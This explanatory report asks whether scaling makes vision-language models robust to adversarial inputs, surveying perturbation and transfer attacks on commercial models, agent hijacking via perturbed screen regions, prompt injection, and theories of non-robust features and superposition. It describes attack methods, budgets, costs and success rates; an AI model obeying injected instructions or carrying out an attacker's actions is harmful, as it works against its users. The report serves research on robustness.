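# Will larger vision-language models become robust to adversarial inputs on their own?

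## What adversarial inputs are and what the question asks

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on such models. An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model err or obey the attacker, and the best-studied kind is an ordinary photograph with small, computed changes to its pixels. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a photograph of a panda in this way, slightly enough that it still looked like a panda. Commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a dog. The researchers used them through the normal web pages and had no access to the models' inner workings.

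Vulnerability to adversarial inputs is older than vision-language models. Researchers had documented it in image classifiers, simpler programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, before Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Models have grown enormously since then, and many of their early failings have lessened with size and data. Whether this one will also lessen without training aimed at it depends partly on what "larger", "robust" and "on their own" mean.

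### The path of an image through the model

The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers, for the language model to use. It first cuts the image into small squares called patches. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which the encoder then updates each patch's vector using all the others, so the vectors capture both local detail and the overall layout. A projection converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

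*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes images. The model divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, 4,096 in all, each 14 pixels wide. It then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 "visual tokens", the counterparts of the words and word fragments in its text input.

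The projection can be very simple. For LLaVA, an influential early model, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP, the best-known family of vision encoders, and connected it to a language model with a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the visual tokens. Training updated the matrix and the language model but not the encoder. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) kept both the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the projection between them.

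In this design, the language model never receives the pixels. A perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to mislead a model. If it moves the vectors for an image of a panda close to those for a dog, the language model has only dog-like vectors to work with. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that vision-language models may inherit the weaknesses of their encoders.

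Growth in size goes mostly into the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes open models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two smallest models use an encoder of about 300 million parameters, and the rest use one of about 400 million by default. The language model is almost thirty times larger in the 235-billion version than in the 8-billion version, but the encoder is the same size. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found that the encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open models. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has the same encoder as a 3-billion one, the share was 0.9%. Encoders can still improve without growing, since the Qwen team trains its encoder further along with the rest of the model. But a model's total parameter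 count is a poor guide to its encoder, which is the component most image attacks work on, and outsiders usually don't know the encoder's size in closed commercial models.

An agent adds actions to this path. OpenAI's *computer using agent* repeatedly takes in a screenshot, reasons about the next step, then clicks or types with a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a version for developers in which the model returns a list of actions, and a surrounding program carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot, until the model requests no more actions. Anyone who controls part of the screen can try to influence the model with each new screenshot, and there may be no person checking the output before it takes effect. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) perturbed small regions of a screen so that agents working on harmless tasks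 carried out harmful actions when those regions came into view. This kind of attack is called agent hijacking, because the agent carries out an attacker's action instead of its user's task.

### The worst permitted change

In ordinary speech a robust machine is one that copes with rough conditions. Research on adversarial inputs uses a stricter sense, in which robustness is correct behaviour under the worst change that the rules of the test permit. The usual rule is a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that achieves

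$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change in $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. A model is robust on an image if no perturbation within the budget makes its answer wrong. Robust accuracy, the usual summary for a classifier, is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

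Budgets come as fractions such as 8/255 because a standard digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. At 8/255, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can therefore change to any red from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. That gives 17 values for each number and 17³ = 4,913 possible colours for the pixel, all close to the original. These options multiply across pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 of these numbers, so the count of different images within the budget has roughly 185,000 digits.

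Modest differences in budget can change a result greatly. With the stronger version of their attack, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy steered GPT-5 towards a description of their choosing for 26% of images at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 97% at 16/255. Changes within a budget can also be visible. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 described some attacked images as textured, painterly or distorted. Researchers use the budget as a stand-in for what people can notice because it is easy to compute with, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called for fuller measures of visual similarity.

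Attackers cannot try every image within a budget, so they search, and the standard method is projected gradient descent. It starts from the original image or a random point near it and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It then shifts every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one (the "projection"), and repeats. It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Zini and colleagues ran 50 rounds of a close relative of this method, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, allowed up to 500 when they used it as a comparison for their own attack. To steer the model towards a chosen answer, the attacker instead minimises a measure of distance from that answer.

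Mądry and colleagues restarted such a search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the search comes close to the true maximum. A better search may succeed where another fails, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over images as they happen to come, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$, and ordinary testing measures it. Robust training would instead minimise the average worst-case loss, $\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where $\delta$ is a perturbation within a set budget. Blurred, dark or unusual photographs count towards the ordinary average, because nobody chose the blur to fool a particular model. If only one in a million of the perturbations within the budget changed a model's answer,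 tests with random noise would almost never find one, but an attacker with a good search method could do so routinely. A new generation of models may therefore handle bad photographs far better than the last and still be no harder to attack.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The search just described uses gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attack made with access to the target's weights is called white-box, and one made without it is called black-box. A black-box attacker has to learn from the model's replies or work on a substitute. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses open models as substitutes, computing the perturbation on them and then trying it on the closed model. To attack the commercial models, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy optimised their perturbations on eight open vision encoders, including several versions of CLIP, so that the result would not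 depend on the quirks of any single encoder.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, an earlier method, FOA-Attack, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20% of images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's newer method succeeded on 64%, in the version that, like FOA-Attack, sent no queries to Claude while preparing the images. The model and budget were the same, so the difference is due entirely to the attack.

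The attacker's aim matters as much. An untargeted attack only has to make the model's answer wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer. Zini and colleagues tested both kinds on four open models, with white-box access to the encoder and a perturbation budget of about 13/255. Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model, while targeted attacks, which used randomly paired source and target images, succeeded on between 2% and 41%. An untargeted attack may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter, but taking over an agent generally requires a targeted one, because the attacker needs a specific output.

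### Three kinds of misleading image

An image can mislead a model through perturbations that people cannot see, or through visible words and objects that are misleading, such as a label reading "sugar" on a jar of salt or a cardboard police officer at the roadside. People fall for some of the visible kind too. The rest of the picture or general knowledge often provides clues to the truth, which a more capable model could use.

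Another kind of adversarial input is prompt injection, which places instructions in content that an agent reads. For example, a web page or an image in an email may contain an instruction to forward the user's files. The model can read the instruction correctly and still go wrong by obeying it. Greater capability could make a model more or less vulnerable. A model that reads small or stylised text better is exposed to more hidden instructions, but one that better understands whose instructions count should ignore more of them.

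These kinds partly overlap. The screen patches of Aichberger and colleagues contain no readable instruction, yet they hijack agents as a written instruction would. Researchers also do not always separate the kinds. In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cover perturbed pixels, pictures of harmful text and prompt injection together, and note that researchers have no agreed definition of adversarial robustness for these models. But evidence that scale helps against misleading labels would not show that it helps against perturbations, or the reverse.

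### What "on their own" can mean

Ordinary scaling means adding parameters, data and compute, with no training against attacks. On the narrowest reading of the question, ordinary scaling alone must remove the weakness. A broader reading also allows the general training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, particularly training to follow instructions and reason in steps. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, learning from stronger models, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. None of these steps is designed to defend against attacks. The broadest reading adds adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs until it learns to answer them correctly.

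In this report, models become robust "on their own" only if the robustness comes from ordinary scaling, with or without general instruction and reasoning training. If robustness appears only when developers train against attacks, the answer is no, even if that training helps large models more than small ones.

This distinction is hard to check in closed models because companies seldom disclose everything that went into training them. When one of these models resists an attack, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is size, general training or deliberate defence. Families of open models that differ in little besides size provide clearer evidence, though they are rarely the most capable models of their time.

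### What would count as success

The most demanding standard for robustness is that no permitted perturbation ever causes a failure, or, in the terms of Mądry and colleagues, that the average worst-case loss falls to nearly zero. A weaker standard is human-level robustness, where the model errs only where a person would. This is hard to test fairly because nobody can compute gradients through a person. A third standard allows attacks to exist as long as they cost more than they earn. Perturbations are currently cheap by that measure. The stronger version of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack cost roughly $0.15 to $0.21 per image in query fees and took about nine minutes of computation, while the version that never queried the target had no query fees.

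Under any of these standards, researchers must decide when a free-text answer counts as a failure, and the measured success rate depends heavily on that choice. The 97% success rate against GPT-5 uses a lenient similarity threshold. On the same test, 91% of the answers matched at least one of three keywords for the target picture, but only 22% matched all three. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was present and denied the real one. In their white-box tests on Qwen3-VL at 4/255, the model confirmed the false object in 81% of images, but all three conditions held in only 38%.

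Attackers can also retry, which matters most for agents. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate per attempt can therefore become a high success rate per scenario when retries are possible.

The cost standard is the most practical one for agent hijacking. Hijacking is transient if ordinary scaling and general training lower its success rate until attacks are no longer worthwhile, and keep it that low against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence. It is persistent if larger models remain worth attacking unless developers add measures aimed at attackers, such as adversarial training or limits on what the agent may do without asking. Those measures may still reduce a weakness that is persistent in this sense.

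## Why small perturbations work: the debate over non-robust features

Whether ordinary scaling can remove this weakness depends partly on its cause. If perturbations exploit accidental errors in a model, such as quirks it picked up from too little training data, more data and better training should gradually reduce those errors. But scaling gives a model no reason to stop using patterns that help it predict correctly, even if perturbations can exploit them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that standard attacks largely exploit these helpful patterns. The debate that followed has mostly concerned small image classifiers, but the vision encoders in vision-language models also learn predictive patterns from pixels.

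### Patterns that help but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Suppose a classifier must tell cats ($y = +1$) from dogs ($y = -1$). A feature is useful if, on average, it agrees in sign with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this stays true after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image:

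$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on normal images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. For example, if permitted perturbations can shift any feature by 0.1, a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs keeps its sign. But the same shift can reverse a faint pattern in the pixels that averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A classifier still gains accuracy on normal images by using such patterns, especially if it can add up many of them, and people looking at the images would never notice them.

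### Training on altered images

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation rather than the largest change to any one pixel value. Their main limit of 0.5 would change each value by about 2.3/255 if the perturbation were spread evenly over an image.

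One experiment tried to remove the non-robust features, using a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. For each training image, say of a ship, the researchers took a random image and altered it until the classifier's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the ship. They labelled the result "ship". The altered image contained the ship patterns that the robust classifier used, and the rest of its content was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new classifier on this "robust dataset" without adversarial training and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built another dataset in the same way using an ordinary classifier.

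| Training | Normal images | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced some robustness once the data had changed, so the training method and the type of network cannot fully explain the vulnerability. But the protection was limited when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on how much each pixel value could change. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for adversarial training. They found signs that the new classifier had gone back to using non-robust features. Selecting images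 for their robust features does not force a classifier to rely on those features, which makes it less likely that better data alone would be enough.

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. The researchers assigned each training image a target class, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. With targets chosen at random, it got 63.3% right. With a fixed rule, under which every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog", it got 43.7% right. Guessing would score 10%. On a nine-class version of the larger ImageNet collection, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

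This works because a perturbed image of a bird contains both the visible bird and the faint patterns that made the original classifier label it "cat". The new classifier learns to associate these faint patterns with the label "cat". Ordinary photographs of cats contain them too, which is why the original classifier had come to use them. The new classifier can therefore recognise many real cats without being trained on any cat labelled as one. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the original classifier, the new one would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

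The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these results in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contained traces of visible, robust features. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only ten provably robust features. After training with random targets, it scored 23.5% on normal images, so some of the 63.3% probably came from visible cues. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore the more convincing result, even though it is lower. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that relied on visible shapes would have called every test bird a cat and scored close to zero.

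*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offered a different explanation. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images still scored 49.7% on normal ones. In Wallace's view, a trained network's errors contain information about what it has learned, and a new network can learn it from them whether or not the images are perturbed.

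### Perturbations that exploit bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that perturbations can also succeed without using any helpful pattern. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that misled one classifier but not ten others with the same design and training data but different random starting points. At 8/255, these perturbations misled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard ones. They misled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for standard perturbations. They were also useless for learning. A classifier trained on images with these perturbations, relabelled by the fixed rule, got 2.5% of normal images right, against 23.7% when the training images had standard perturbations.

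Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to exploit. Its images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can separate the two even when an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. The weakness came from memorising noise, so more data and cleaner labels could fix it.

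Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They claimed that the useful but fragile features would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace's explanation. Nakkiran's relabelled images also captured a trained network's errors, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about normal images. They argued that a network can learn about normal images from such errors only if the errors involve features that also occur in normal images.

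How much each cause matters seems to depend on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and showed the perturbed images to four copies trained from different starting points. If the copies barely changed their answers, the researchers counted the perturbation as a bug. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255 but 0.2% at 8/255. The method may undercount bugs because it misses any that the separately trained copies share.

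The same researchers tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a general improvement to training that favours solutions whose performance changes little when the network's weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 to about 16%. However, the average change needed to alter the useful features stayed at about 3.3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255. If general improvements in larger models work in the same way, they will remove bugs but leave the fragile features in place.

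### Do the features survive a change of training method?

All these classifiers learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets using Ilyas and colleagues' method and trained networks on them using labels, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) or diffusion (removing added noise). They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal images.

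On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial perturbations transferred well between three label-trained networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and that a "real" feature should be useful under every method.

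This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it, because an attacker can exploit any pattern the target network uses, even one that would not help another kind of network. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and these did not transfer to other training methods either. Each method seems to produce its own fragile patterns. For vision-language models, this suggests that encoders trained like CLIP, by matching images to captions, would share more weaknesses with one another than with older classifiers. That would help explain why perturbations computed on open encoders can mislead closed commercial models.

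Li and colleagues also found that the robust dataset gave little protection outside the original setting. Under a stronger combination of attacks at 4/255, the least robust of the four networks trained on it had an accuracy of 0.23%. The researchers infer that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

### Many small changes that add up

An older explanation does not depend on particular patterns in the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of the $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by

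$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a 224 × 224 image ($n$ = 150,528), with $m$ at 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, the attack shifts the total by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.12. This is why a network can ignore heavy noise and still fail under a much fainter perturbation.

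Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the full network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried a one-step attack that treats the whole network as linear. They tested it on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25 (about 64/255), which is large but left the digits readable. A network that normally made under 2% errors got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong.

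Later evidence suggests that linearity is only a partial explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a normal image and its perturbed version lie in the same linear region of the network, and found that they do not. The network also behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why training on perturbed images of birds can teach a network to recognise cats. It does explain why many tiny changes can add up, but something else must determine which directions the network is sensitive to.

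### Crowded representations

One candidate is the way networks store what they learn. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, meaning numbers in their internal vectors. Such a network gives each feature its own direction, but with more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. This arrangement is superposition. In a simple case, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

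$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from other features. A normal image contains few features at once, so interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the reading of the target rises by 0.5 although nothing in the image resembles it.

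Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. There, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal activity into individual features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a sign of less interference between features. In the network's last stage, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images. But nobody could adjust superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not determine how much of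 its vulnerability superposition causes.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) removed superposition in a small artificial task by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. They then tested vision transformers, the type of network that most vision encoders use, on CIFAR-10. When they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with how attacks affected classes other than the source and target. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so crowding among the classes cannot be the only cause of their vulnerability. Interference in earlier layers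 might explain the rest. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Superposition can also account for the results of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation activates interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the patterns in the data themselves, whereas under superposition it depends on how a network stores them. A feature that is fragile when it overlaps with others can be robust in a network that stores it separately.

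Both explanations predict that attacks will transfer between models, so successful transfer does not settle the debate. Ilyas and colleagues expect separately trained networks to learn the same fragile patterns, while Stevinson and colleagues expect them to arrange their features in similar ways. In the artificial task, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement.

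### From fragile features to scale

The work of Ilyas and colleagues supports an argument that ordinary scaling will not make models robust:

1. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves its predictions.
2. Some patterns that improve predictions are fragile.
3. Ordinary scaling does not change what training rewards.
4. So scaled models will keep using fragile patterns.

Training rewards any predictive pattern because the loss does not depend on how the model reached its answers. This applies equally to matching images with captions. However, a model may fail to learn a pattern that training would reward, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain types of network. The fixed-rule experiment shows that ordinary classifiers readily learn such fragile features. In that dataset, the visible bird predicted the label "cat"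 perfectly well, yet the new classifiers relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones.

There is strong evidence that some predictive patterns are fragile in classifiers trained on labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. These experiments show that networks learn from particular patterns that small perturbations can add. Nakkiran objects that the formal definition is too loose, because for any robust feature one can define a fragile twin that agrees with it on every natural image, but the experiments do not depend on that definition. The evidence is weaker for encoders trained on captions, since these experiments used classifiers.

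It is less clear whether scaling leaves what training rewards unchanged. The loss is still an average over normal images, but more varied data can change which patterns reduce it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are artefacts of a particular dataset from those tied to meaningful features. For example, compression traces from one image source might predict labels in a small dataset but not across the whole web, while the fine texture of fur helps to identify cats everywhere. More data should stop models relying on the artefacts, but it does not stop them relying on patterns like fur texture.

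Finally, the conclusion assumes that larger models will not rely so heavily on robust patterns that the fragile ones stop mattering. The premises do not rule this out, but training for accuracy alone does not push a model in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task in which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that deep networks with enough units can represent robust solutions, but that standard training does not optimize for them. The argument is a good reason to expect some weakness to persist, but it does not predict how severe the weakness will be in a model of a given size.

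### Larger models and shape

There is some evidence that larger models do shift towards the patterns people use. Researchers test this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

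When an image's shape and texture suggest different labels, people strongly favour shape. Standard classifiers such as ResNet-50 choose texture 70–80% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer over five times the size of the previous largest. Its balance between shape and texture was closer to people's than any earlier model's, and they also reported improved robustness.

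This counts against the simplest version of the scale argument, in which making a model larger never changes what it relies on. But it is not evidence of worst-case robustness, because the shape test, like a test on blurred or dark photographs, averages results over images that were not optimized to mislead the model being tested. A model also has to compute shapes from pixels, and if that computation is fragile, an attacker can make the model detect a different shape.

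Experiments that changed shape bias directly also found no simple link between shape bias and robustness. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), models with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that the most adversarially robust models were adversarially trained ones that balanced shape and texture, with a shape bias score of about 0.5, rather than those that favoured shape most.

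Robustness may lead to shape bias more than the reverse. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), adversarial training gave classifiers a strong shape bias, partly because they learned smoother filters that block noise in individual pixels. A model can also acquire a shape bias without becoming large. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) produced this bias by modelling training on human visual development, using datasets of at most 1.5 million images.

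The shape score is also an imperfect measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the supposed textures in the test images often contain outlines of the object they came from. *Visual Anagrams* finds that removing the texture from the background changes the scores. Some of the apparent progress towards human vision may therefore be an artifact of the test images.

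### What each account predicts

The researchers behind these accounts mostly did not make forecasts about large vision-language models, but their explanations have different implications for scale.

| Cause of the weakness | More parameters | More data | Supervision from captions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | Little help, since a larger model can use more fragile patterns | Removes artefacts of single datasets but not general patterns | Changes which patterns are useful, with some still fragile | Ordinarily trained models resist strong attacks once they are large enough |
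| Bugs | Mixed, since larger models can also memorise more noise | Steady improvement | Helps if it reduces memorisation | The weakness stays the same as data grow and labels get cleaner |
| Shortcuts tied to a training method | Little change | Little change | New shortcuts replace the old ones | Attacks transfer as well between training methods as within one |
| Linearity | Little change, unless images also become larger | Little change | Little change | Less linear networks are just as vulnerable |
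| Superposition | Helps if dimensions grow faster than the features stored | More features to store, so more crowding | Captions cover more concepts than labels, so more crowding | Networks with little interference are just as easy to attack |

There is already evidence against the linearity account, but its point about image size remains relevant. The 896 × 896 images that Gemma 3 processes contain 16 times as many values as 224 × 224 images. If the average magnitude of the weights stayed the same, an attacker with the same limit on the change to each pixel could shift a linear unit's output 16 times as far.

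The superposition explanation leaves more room for scale to help, although large models are still crowded. Stevinson and colleagues note that the language model Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 words and word fragments. When developers add dimensions to a vision-language model's language model but keep the same vision encoder, as in most of the Qwen3-VL family, crowding inside the encoder does not change.

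Fixing bugs is the clearest way for data alone to improve robustness. But if the results of Crawford and colleagues hold for larger models, this would help mainly at perturbation budgets of around 3/255 or less. At 8/255, a common budget in attacks on vision-language models, almost every successful perturbation in their ordinary classifier altered useful features, so removing every bug would have made little difference.

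## How much size and data robustness requires in theory

Patterns that survive small perturbations may take more examples to learn, or a larger model to represent, than fragile ones. Theorists have calculated how many more examples or how much larger a model is needed for simplified kinds of data. If these requirements are large but finite, past models may have lacked robustness only because they and their datasets were too small.

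### More examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes whose centres are $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each example is one of the centres plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad y = \pm 1$$

Here $x$ has $d$ values, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and each value of $\theta$ has a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ is on the order of $d^{1/4}$, or about 20 for a 224 × 224 colour image. No single value reveals much about the class, but one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier combines the weak evidence from all the values by using the example as a template and checking whether a new image agrees with it overall.

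But the template is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit that. Suppose the learner averages $n$ examples, which cuts the noise in the template to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A correct match scores about $d$. While noise still dominates the template, moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by roughly $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The classifier therefore resists the attack only if

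$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough and that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, no learner can succeed with fewer. Below that number, every learning algorithm's accuracy under attack is close to chance, however large its model. The attacker can estimate the centre from the same examples and subtract the estimate, which makes the two classes look alike to any learner trained only on those examples. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, going from 224 × 224 to 896 × 896 images would quadruple the number of examples required.

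But the gap depends on the data. If every value is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding, so robustness needs no extra examples. Rounding helped networks on MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

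The extra examples don't need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) returned to the same Gaussian task and used a classifier trained on a few labelled examples to label the rest. This needed only a constant factor more examples than learning with full labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain that unlabelled data helps because part of robustness is giving the same answer before and after a perturbation, which a learner can check without knowing the right answer. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 that the same number of labelled images gave.

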